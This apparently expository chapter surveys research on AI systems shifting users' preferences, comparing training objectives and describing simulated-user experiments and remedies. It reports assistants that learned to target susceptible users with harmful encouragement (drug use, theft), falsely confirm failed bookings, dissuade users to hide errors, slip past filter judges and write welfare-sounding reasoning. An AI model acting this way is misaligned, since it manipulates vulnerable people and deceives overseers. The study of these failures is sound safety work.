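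Initial reward uses the ratings from before the system started, so the system should gain nothing from changing the person's mind later. This objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, since three steps of influence score −300. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his ratings, the best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back against his present wishes if he returns to his natural state. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a person's first ratings will encourage an unhealthy way of thinking that the person endorsed at the start, even if they were about to question it. Collecting new ratings from time to time may not help, because a conspiracy theorist will again ask for conspiracy theories.

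Always serving a person's initial preferences can also lead the person to abandon them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet, and he comes to hate the life, rating it at −10 per step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial preferences still favour poetry.

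Another of their examples shows how this can happen with an ordinary goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie would score this outcome at 0, up from −1. The anxious Charlie scores it at −5, because he has missed his new target and is worried.

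Two of the objectives rely on the inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Natural-shift reward uses the ratings the person would have given along that path. Because people change anyway, this avoids holding them to what they wanted on the first day. But the assistant can't help anyone develop in a way they would not have managed alone, and Derek is no better off, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, and when he is ambitious he wants the push. Constrained real-time reward uses people's ratings at the time, but allows only policies under which their preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out influence, but it also rules out teaching if the student who learned statistics would not have become a stricter judge of answers on her own. In most of the paper's examples,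 the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

With a myopic reward, the system maximises only the rating of the next step, so it cannot gain from changing later ratings. This leaves natural Bob alone but fails when influence raises the next rating. For example, readers may rate a clickbait headline highly when they first see it, so a myopic system serves it, even though they may then grow disillusioned with everything the service recommends. A myopic system is also likely to be worse at anything that takes planning.

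With privileged reward, the designer picks one frame of mind as the correct one and uses its ratings throughout. The system behaves correctly if that choice is right, but the difficulty is in making the right choice. One popular candidate is the frame of mind people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that this helps when only a person's beliefs have changed, but argues that it leaves out real changes in values, since informed preferences can change too. Designers also can't collect ratings from an ideally informed person. They could instead average over a person's past, present and future selves, but they would then have to choose the weights. Even a well-chosen frame of mind can lead to Derek's problem, because the system may have to move the person out of that frame of mind to serve it.

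The last objective requires that the person, in every frame of mind they could reach, would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call this requirement unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that meet it, they choose one for which no other qualifying policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

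The drawback of this rule is that it is cautious. It compares every option with inaction, so inaction always passes, and for Bob and Diana nothing else does. The rule is also not always safe. Every version of Charlie agrees that two units of water are better than one, so making him anxious passes the test, although he ends up rating his days at −5 instead of −1. The test includes the anxious Charlie's preference for two units over one, but not whether he would rather not be anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

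The table shows the best policy under each objective when Bob begins in his natural frame of mind, Diana begins tired, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Bob or Diana | Derek | Clickbait or news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News until the last step |
| Final | Influence | Push into poetry | News |
| Initial | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
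| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Constrained reward and unambiguous desirability look best in these examples, but largely because doing nothing is a decent outcome in them (the paper counts serving news as inaction). Doing nothing would not be a decent outcome for a tutor or a therapist, whose clients come to change.

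### Which objectives developers already use

Developers rarely choose among these objectives on purpose, but their training methods imply a choice. Carroll and colleagues liken training a recommender by reinforcement learning to optimizing real-time reward, because the system adds up clicks that users make under whatever preferences they have at the time. Most recommenders in use optimize only one step ahead, so they are closer to myopic reward.

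RLHF is harder to classify because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, a rater judges the whole reply after reading it, as in final reward, and anything in the reply that wins the rater over raises the score. Flattery and a confident tone can both do this, which fits the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF raised approval but barely changed correctness. If the whole reply is one step, standard RLHF is myopic, since it maximises approval of the next reply and ignores the rest of the conversation, but it can still lead to sycophancy.

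Other ways of collecting feedback would imply other objectives. Adding up thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for every message in a conversation resembles real-time reward, and asking for one rating at the end resembles final reward. A developer who first learned a user's preferences and then trained the assistant to satisfy them over long simulated conversations would be using something like initial reward. The timing of ratings therefore partly determines which version of the user the assistant serves.

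These matches are loose because they assume that the system can infer someone's frame of mind from what it observes, that people in the same frame of mind change in the same ways, and that training covers enough frames of mind. Real reward models pool ratings from many people at many times. Carroll and colleagues think the result is closest to a privileged objective whose chosen viewpoint is an arbitrary mixture that nobody holds. When paid raters supply the feedback, the system also has an incentive to influence the raters, and how far this carries over to users is an open question.

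### Why changing the horizon does not solve it

In these models, a system influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would under the inaction baseline. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so it doesn't matter whether the system has anything like an intention to change people.

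Bob was safe with a horizon of two steps, which suggests that shortening the horizon could help. Some researchers have recommended this, but others have found cases where a longer horizon removes the incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects.

A system trained over a longer horizon can learn more ways to influence people. If it takes twenty conversations to make someone dependent on an assistant, an assistant trained to optimise over only ten can't learn how to do it.

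A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an early loss of reward. Bob's first conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than doing nothing, but each later one scores 90 points more, so influence is ahead in total by the third step. If the gain were only 1 point a step, influence would be ahead after 111 further steps. The paper proves a general version of this for real-time reward in a simplified setting, where the person has two frames of mind, can't return from the second to the first, and responds predictably. If the long-run average reward is even slightly higher after the change, some horizon is long enough to make influence the best policy.

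A system that optimises over a longer horizon can account for delayed costs. If the horizon is long enough, the system will avoid clickbait, because disillusioned readers give lower ratings later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a horizon long enough to include the cost of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make viewing addictive.

The effects can combine so that influence earns more than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructions, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Over five steps influence earns 4 points against 5 for inaction, but over six it earns 10 against 6. It stays ahead up to fifteen steps (19 against 15) and falls behind at sixteen (15 against 16). A developer who tested horizons of three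 and thirty steps would find no incentive to influence, and could easily miss the incentive that exists at ten.

Developers may also be training with a longer horizon than they think. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by predicted watch time for the session. Suppose a recommender does no planning and picks the video with the highest prediction. The predictions come from sessions under the previous version, so a video that tends to lead to more viewing afterwards gets a higher prediction. Refitting the predictions estimates how much viewing followed from the last version's choices, and picking the video with the highest new prediction improves on those choices. Repeating these two steps is a standard way of solving a long-horizon problem. Carroll and colleagues show that retraining of this kind converges to the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough and the audience's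 responses don't change for other reasons. By the same logic, a developer who rewards replies after which users are more likely to return the next week is training with a horizon of about a week.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a more careful kind of myopia to stop systems from learning multi-step tricks that raise their reward. Training uses a horizon of one step, but the reward for that step includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must predict this without waiting for the results, because rewarding real outcomes could teach the system those tricks again, much as rewarding session watch time does. This could stop an assistant from learning a gradual strategy for changing its user, but a single reply could still win over the overseer, who also has to decide which of the user's possible futures is better. When preferences can change, MONA is therefore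 a form of privileged reward, with the overseer's view as the privileged one.

### Judging by later endorsement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following unambiguous desirability would mostly mean doing nothing, and that AI systems will shape people's preferences whatever designers intend. They propose that a system should improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. These limits are a form of meta-preference, a preference about how one's own preferences change. The idea comes from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which argues that people have good reason to want influences on their preferences to be free of manipulation and in their interest. It adds that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

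One of the limits, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person can be when they look back over the period at its end. This allows for effort that people resent at the time but are glad of afterwards, as Diana is.

Once Bob is a committed conspiracy theorist, he looks back on the influence without dissatisfaction, so it passes the test of reflective endorsement. This test has the same weakness as final reward, because both rely on the preferences a person has after being influenced. Reflective endorsement is somewhat safer as a constraint than as an objective, because the system gains nothing from endorsement beyond the required level. But the system still has an incentive to change people's standards if that is the easiest way to reach that level.

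Carroll and colleagues recount that philosophers had already debated this point about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that the person should approve both before and after. The statistics student would probably pass Pettigrew's test, but Bob would fail it. Even a tired Diana might pass, because Pettigrew asks for a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to what they value at other times. She would fail if she were asked only what she wants while tired. This seems the best of the simple tests, though it works only if somebody asks for the person's judgement before the influence starts.

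Regret is also a poor way to count harm. *Who's in Charge?* looked for real conversations in which an assistant had distorted someone's values. It counted a distortion as having occurred only if the user had absorbed a value from the assistant and later expressed regret or disowned it. This avoids counting ordinary persuasion as harm, but it also excludes Bob, who never regrets or disowns his new values.

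The weight a later judgement deserves depends on why it differs from the earlier one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. The later answers should count for more if people were working out what they think, but if the answers merely fluctuate, the developer needs a method that tolerates noise. The developer may not be able to tell which has happened from the answers alone.

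Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that people's preferences depend on. They can include this requirement because their model records beliefs separately from preferences. It distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's if the conspiracy theories are false and the nudge involves no deception. The requirement won't help when someone's tastes change without any false belief. For example, Alice could know exactly what junk food does to her and stop minding.

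A third limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper goals and values. It should discourage a system from feeding cravings that people wish they didn't have. But a system could also reduce the conflict by weakening the deeper values, for example by making Alice stop caring about her health. Another rule, for uncertain cases, is to keep people's future options open. This would discourage a system from trapping someone in a frame of mind, but it gives little guidance on which options matter.

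The remaining limit, bounded influence, caps how far people's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. The cap applies both to the gap at each moment and to the total of these gaps over time. With a cap of zero, average preferences must follow the baseline exactly, which is close to constrained real-time reward. With a generous cap, Bob can become a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the cap should be. Their formula also compares average preferences, so if preferences are points on a scale, a policy that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes would count as having no influence.

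The proposal therefore doesn't escape the original difficulty. Kanwal and Tran say that designers still have to decide which changes count as improvements. The proposal does add a list of things to measure besides ratings. Factual error is probably the most useful of these, because people can often check it without first deciding whose preferences count.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

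Bob's system gains by changing him. An assistant can also cause trouble by preventing change, as the therapy chatbot did, and in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind modelled how this might happen gradually. In the model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each person has values V, the assistant has an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the person best in present social conditions. For one person and one assistant, the rules are:

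change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the assistant's influence on the person, w is how quickly the person learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The paper calls α "alignment strength", which it notes is an unusual use of the term. The assistant learns only from the past, so whenever the person's values are changing, its influence pulls them back towards what they were.

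Suppose social conditions change at a steady speed v. In the long run V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For M to keep up, it must trail V by v/λ. The assistant then holds the person back by αv/λ at each step, and the person's own learning has to make up for that as well as for the change in conditions. The person therefore ends up behind E by:

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, λ = 0.1), someone whose assistant has no influence lags by 0.04. The default influence (α = 0.1) doubles the lag to 0.08, and an influence of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. Faster updating reduces the lag, which falls to 0.048 if λ rises to 0.5 while α stays at 0.1.

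The distance between the person and the assistant's estimate, v/λ, doesn't depend on α, so someone who trusts an assistant because it seems to understand them would have no warning, however far it was holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and suggest that sycophancy would make it harder to notice when the estimate is out of date.

The paper proves that the total error in this model always rises with α, so the error is smallest under the cautious choice of giving the assistant almost no influence on its user's values. The paper also proposes letting α vary, so that the assistant's influence weakens whenever the person is far from E and recovers once they have caught up. In simulations, this frees people from outdated values, particularly if the assistant also updates faster.

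But the assistant can do this only if it has some measure of E, the best values for the circumstances. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, E is a privileged frame of mind, and a designer who knew it would hardly need the rest of the theory. In the model, anyone who resists the prevailing conditions also counts as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity and say they are not making ethical prescriptions.

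The model is more useful as a warning about slow updating, which developers can address. Its assistants only pull people towards their own past preferences. Nothing in the model rewards an assistant for moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, so it can't represent what happened to Bob. The population version connects many pairs of people and assistants, and lets entrenched users slow changes in the norms around them.

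### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shift reward, constrained reward, unambiguous desirability and bounded influence all compare the system with a baseline, usually inaction. The definition of influence does too. In the examples, inaction is one of the available actions, but for real products it is much less clear what counts as inaction.

A social media feed has to show something, so it is unclear what inaction would mean for it. Researchers who study how feeds amplify content have compared them with posts in reverse chronological order, which is probably the most common choice, and with other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Suppose someone would want to watch two hours of political videos a week if the platform didn't exist, four hours with a chronological feed and five with the recommender. The recommender's influence is three hours compared with no platform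 but one hour compared with the chronological feed, so a two-hour cap on influence would forbid it under the first comparison and allow it under the second. A chatbot's inaction could mean refusing to answer, giving a bland answer or not existing, in which case the person might ask a friend or use a competitor's chatbot.

The choice of baseline can make a rule much weaker than it looks. Unambiguous desirability requires every version of the person to do at least as well as under the baseline. If the baseline is a feed of random videos, which hardly anyone enjoys, a recommender could meet this requirement and still steer people a good deal. A designer seeking approval for a product would therefore have a strong incentive to pick a poor baseline.

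The absence of the system does not make the baseline neutral either. Without her assistant, Alice's taste in food would develop among advertisements for fast food. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor as the comparison. This is sensible, since a tutor is often the real alternative, but it requires judging in advance that a tutor's influence is acceptable, which is part of the ethical decision that the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

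Even an agreed baseline is hard to measure. A trial that randomly assigns some people to go without an assistant can estimate how preferences develop on average, but not how a particular user's would have developed. Unambiguous desirability is even harder to check, because it requires ratings from versions of the person who may never exist. As assistants spread, people who don't use one will increasingly read text that assistants wrote and talk to people who use them, so assistants will influence the comparison group too. In a simulation, researchers can run the same user both with and without the system, and they have used this to test penalties on preference shift.

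## Training experiments with simulated users

With simulated users, researchers can set preferences in advance, track how they change, and rerun the same user without the system. They can also train an assistant in ways that nobody should try on real patients or voters.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration using a game with no users. A program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earned one point more in the next. A program trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and with ordinary training it did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now cooperated, because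 those that had cooperated earlier were ahead when the programs were compared.

In a simulated news recommender, systems trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than those trained the ordinary way, but their users' interests also changed faster and further. This happened only after the recommenders were right more than 60% of the time. Krueger and colleagues had designed the simulated users to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so some change was built in, but the training method caused the extra change. A developer can therefore expose a system to an incentive to influence users by changing the training method, even if the reward stays the same.

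### Training on simulated thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an assistant learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all the test conversations. Another language model wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations, such as a man trying to quit smoking while stressed at work.

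In each round, the assistant talked to a new batch of users played by a language model, which rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the ten highest-rated of every 160 conversations as thumbs up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs down. Training made the assistant more likely to reply as it had in the top ten and less likely to reply as it had in the bottom ten. The new version then talked to the next batch, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

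The researchers tried four settings, and in each of them they expected that some users might reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user badly wanted to do | Encourage it and leave out the harm |
| Bookings | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
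| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained assistant called her plan clever, told her she was only borrowing, and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

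The assistant sent only one or two messages in each conversation, so this behaviour did not depend on a long optimisation horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that harm was not much greater than in the short conversations.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up smoking or gambling enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The booking result probably depends least on unusual users, because no user can see a failed tool call, and anyone might give a thumbs up to a false confirmation before discovering that they have no booking.

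The experiment also did not measure preference shift. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", and distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to what a person values. The pharmacist already wanted permission to gamble when the conversation started, and the assistant learned to give it. In the earlier example of 100 users, the same behaviour could raise approval without changing anyone's preferences.

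### When two users in a hundred are susceptible

In real therapy conversations, many people would rate honest advice higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a group who rewarded good advice. The assistant could read notes about each user, which described susceptible users as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

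Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also tested a version trained with 10% susceptible users on the same simulated man twice, with different notes about him each time. He owned a restaurant, had been off methamphetamine for three days and could hardly stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the assistant's guidance, it told him to take a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family, it praised him for staying clean and questioned whether he needed the drug.

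A calculation with invented ratings shows why training leads to this. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement at 9 and good advice at 4, while the others rate encouragement at 2 and good advice at 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, an assistant that encourages everyone averages 2.14, one that gives everyone good advice averages 7.92, and one that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the others good advice averages 8.02. Targeting the susceptible users therefore earns the highest average rating, but it beats giving everyone good advice by only 0.1, which a developer would hardly notice.

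Choosing training examples from the extremes may strengthen the effect. Only the top sixteenth of conversations count, so if susceptible users give the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the thumbs up even if they make up only 2% of conversations.

Deleting the notes about gullibility would not solve the problem. In further runs, half of the users were susceptible. In one, the only clue was that the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the notes described people as gullible. In another run, both groups began with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart by their replies. With these poorer clues, it behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others, who never rewarded harmful behaviour.

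The researchers also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It did this even though it had not written out any reasoning during training. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about anything like intent. It is also a poor safeguard, because a reviewer who skimmed it would see a lot of apparent concern for the user's welfare.

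### Safety data and filters

One obvious remedy is to keep training the assistant on examples of safe behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed two publicly available safety datasets into every round, and in one condition these made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting this reduced harmful behaviour only slightly. A likely reason is that the safety examples do not look much like a therapy session with notes about the client, so the assistant could behave well on them and still win approval from susceptible users through harmful behaviour.

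The other remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly the best, and the filters failed in two ways.

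In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised harmful conversations well. The ones it let through were much milder than the assistant's usual output, yet after training on them the assistant still behaved harmfully. This is probably because a filter with a fixed limit leaves borderline cases as the highest-rated examples. Training makes these cases typical, and random variation in the next round then produces replies beyond the limit. The judge removes those replies from the training data but does not stop the assistant from writing them.

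In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the assistant stopped making them but learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive, but this helped little. Travellers will eventually discover that a confirmation was false, but if they are talked out of booking, they may never learn that the tool failed. The Tesla drivers adapted to their car's attention check in a similar way when they learned to nudge the wheel.

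### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Some models trained with added safety data scored as safer than the original but still encouraged harmful plans in therapy, so a developer relying on these scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

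The learned behaviour also appeared outside the conversations used in training. For instance, the model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings, which it had not trained on. The tests missed the harm because they contained few of the situations that triggered it, such as a dependent user asking for permission. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, although nobody put this one there deliberately.

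They recommend inspecting conversations from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice only the developer can do. An outside tester who doesn't know which users rewarded bad behaviour has to guess at the cues. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is a recent attempt to measure manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. General rankings are unlikely to be enough, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's rank for manipulation on one task does not carry over to others. The most extreme rates in that paper also required instructions that explicitly permitted manipulation, which deployed assistants do not usually have.

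### Larger and newer models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small even in 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated the training that year on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased significantly. They tuned the training less carefully for these models, so the increase is probably an underestimate. But 27 billion parameters is still modest, and the net effect on current models is hard to predict, because a more capable model would probably be better at identifying susceptible users, while a more capable judge would catch more of the subtle cases.

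*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) has since reported a related problem with feedback from real users of a public chatbot. It describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. When the team compared versions of the chatbot, these predictions agreed well with its ordinary reward model, but they were open to reward hacking when used as training targets. Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, much as Meta's users left hearts on goodbyes. Some kinds of conversation attracted more approval than others, so the model could score a reply by the kind of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality.

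After an experiment with one version failed, the team stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This still favours replies that users like, but less strongly. The report supports the claim that training on user feedback can go wrong in a real product, but it does not show an assistant singling out vulnerable people.

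### What a simulated user can establish

Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same, and they do not claim that it can. It does show that if some users respond this way, the training objective rewards exploiting them, and an assistant trained with an ordinary method learns to do so within a few rounds. A survey of real users could not establish this as clearly, because it would not show what an assistant trained on their ratings would learn.

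The result at 2% makes the missing number less important, but still relevant. If the share of susceptible users were small enough, the assistant would meet too few of them to learn from, and the experiments did not find that threshold. The size of the harm also depends on whether real people act on the advice. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF, which shows that training can exploit real judges, but their experiments used factual questions and code, where the stakes were lower.

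Simulated users may also differ from people in ways nobody intended. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated people is really an observational study. This could happen if changing one detail in a prompt also changes the language model's other assumptions about the person. A simulated user described as gullible might also become less educated, or more polite when giving ratings. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how simulated and real users resist an assistant.

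These problems matter less in a search for failures. *SimAI* (2026) uses simulated vulnerable users to look for conversations in which an assistant might reinforce psychotic beliefs. It found patterns of failure similar to those psychologists had found by playing the patients themselves. Researchers can repeat a simulated test thousands of times, and the transcripts show what the assistant would say to someone who wrote those messages. Studies of people are needed to find out how often anyone writes such messages and what happens to those who do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) recruited participants in the United States, Britain and India for experiments on public policy, finance and health, and recorded both the model's tactics and any changes in people's beliefs and behaviour.

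For the same reason, a simulation gives stronger evidence that a remedy fails than that it works. If an assistant gets round a filter when the simulated users are simple, the developer should not rely on that filter. But a remedy that succeeds may do so only because simulated users are simpler than real ones. This limit applies to the three methods below, which try to remove the incentive itself.

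### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that developers forecast how a recommender would change its users before deploying it, and train it to avoid suspicious changes. In their simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start with roughly the same preference. Users in some parts of the circle choose less randomly and so are easier to keep engaged, which means a recommender that plans ahead gains by moving users there.

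To forecast changes in users' preferences, the researchers trained a model on simulated histories that contained only what a real platform would log, which is the items on offer and the one the user chose. From these, the model estimates the user's current preferences and how they will change next. It then predicts a choice, adds it to the history and repeats. This forecasts preferences under a recommender that has never been used. The method relies on a formula for how preferences lead to choices, in which a better match makes an item exponentially more likely to be chosen. Even when the formula was moderately wrong, the estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that was given the exact rules for how users' preferences change.

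The penalty scores each of the user's choices by their preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The recommender maximises the sum of the three scores. Changing a user's preferences a great deal raises the first score but lowers the other two. The table gives average totals over each simulated user's history. A negative total means that, by the preferences used for that score, the user would on balance have disliked what they chose.

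| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement and does worst by the other two standards. The penalty reverses this, reducing engagement from 7.5 to 5.3, about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company might disagree. Compared with an unpenalised recommender that looks one step ahead, the loss is only about 8%.

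In these runs, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real developer would have to train against the forecasting model, so the researchers tried that too. Trained this way, the long-horizon recommender scored a total of 3.4 without the penalty and 15.5 with it, judged by the users' true preferences. The forecasting model overestimated the total without the penalty, putting it at 7.2, but still ranked the penalised version higher. It could therefore help a developer choose between two systems, but it would be risky to use it to decide whether one system is safe enough.

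The high sums are unsurprising because the penalised recommenders were trained on the sum itself. They show that the penalty can be learned, but not whether it captures what users want. Like other rules that compare people with a baseline, the penalty also counts welcome changes as losses, including those that come from learning. Carroll and colleagues intend the two standards as a cautious list of changes to trust, and accept that the list is incomplete.

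### Ignoring reward gained through the user

A penalty gives the system a reason to keep people near a baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim for a system that has no reason to move people in any direction. They first mark part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good there and easy to do damage on purpose. The system then gets credit only for reward that does not come through a change in the delicate part.

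They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and the long way round is worth 1 point. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the training calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, whatever the robot does. Pushing then gains nothing, and the best choice is the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because the calculation starts from wherever the person now is. (Nothing in it rewards a rescue, either.)

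The same calculation would protect Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the calculation holds his natural frame of mind fixed, each conspiracy theory scores −100 however many follow, so the system doesn't try to convert him. If his friends convert him instead, the system will start to show him conspiracy theories. It will also leave tired Diana on the couch, because it gets no credit for how exercise would change her.

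Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate but left the system free to build loyalty by giving good service. They tried three ways of estimating the interests users would have had without the system's influence: freezing them at their starting point, simulating them under random recommendations, and applying a simple rule for how they usually develop. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with little effect on accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

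Users' interests still drifted considerably. The simulated users come to like whatever they see more of, so an accurate recommender changes their interests even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Even random recommendations had some effect. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many directions, but they also describe a case that a path-specific objective would not prevent, in which the content that most interests someone happens to radicalise them.

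Krueger and colleagues had tried another remedy, called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it cannot benefit from its own influence. This worked in their simple games but not in the recommender. In Farquhar and colleagues' test, it reduced drift at first but later increased it, because swapping also made the recommender more accurate.

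For language models, the main obstacle is calculating how much of a reward came through the delicate part. Except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can measure this, because the same person would have to both change and not change. The developer therefore needs a simulator or strong assumptions about how people respond. They must also decide what to mark as delicate. If users come to an assistant to learn, protecting all of their beliefs would remove the assistant's credit for teaching them.

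### Rating after the consequences

The third method leaves the assistant free to influence people but changes when they give their ratings. In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates advice has to guess how it will turn out, so the assistant can improve the rating by making them too hopeful. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the rater sees a simulated outcome first. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the customer sees the result before comparing the service with another shop's.

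The simulated outcome must not depend on the assistant's description of the product, but it need not be very accurate. If the assistant calls a 4K television 8K, the customer may still buy it but then finds out that it is 4K, so the false claim no longer earns a better rating.

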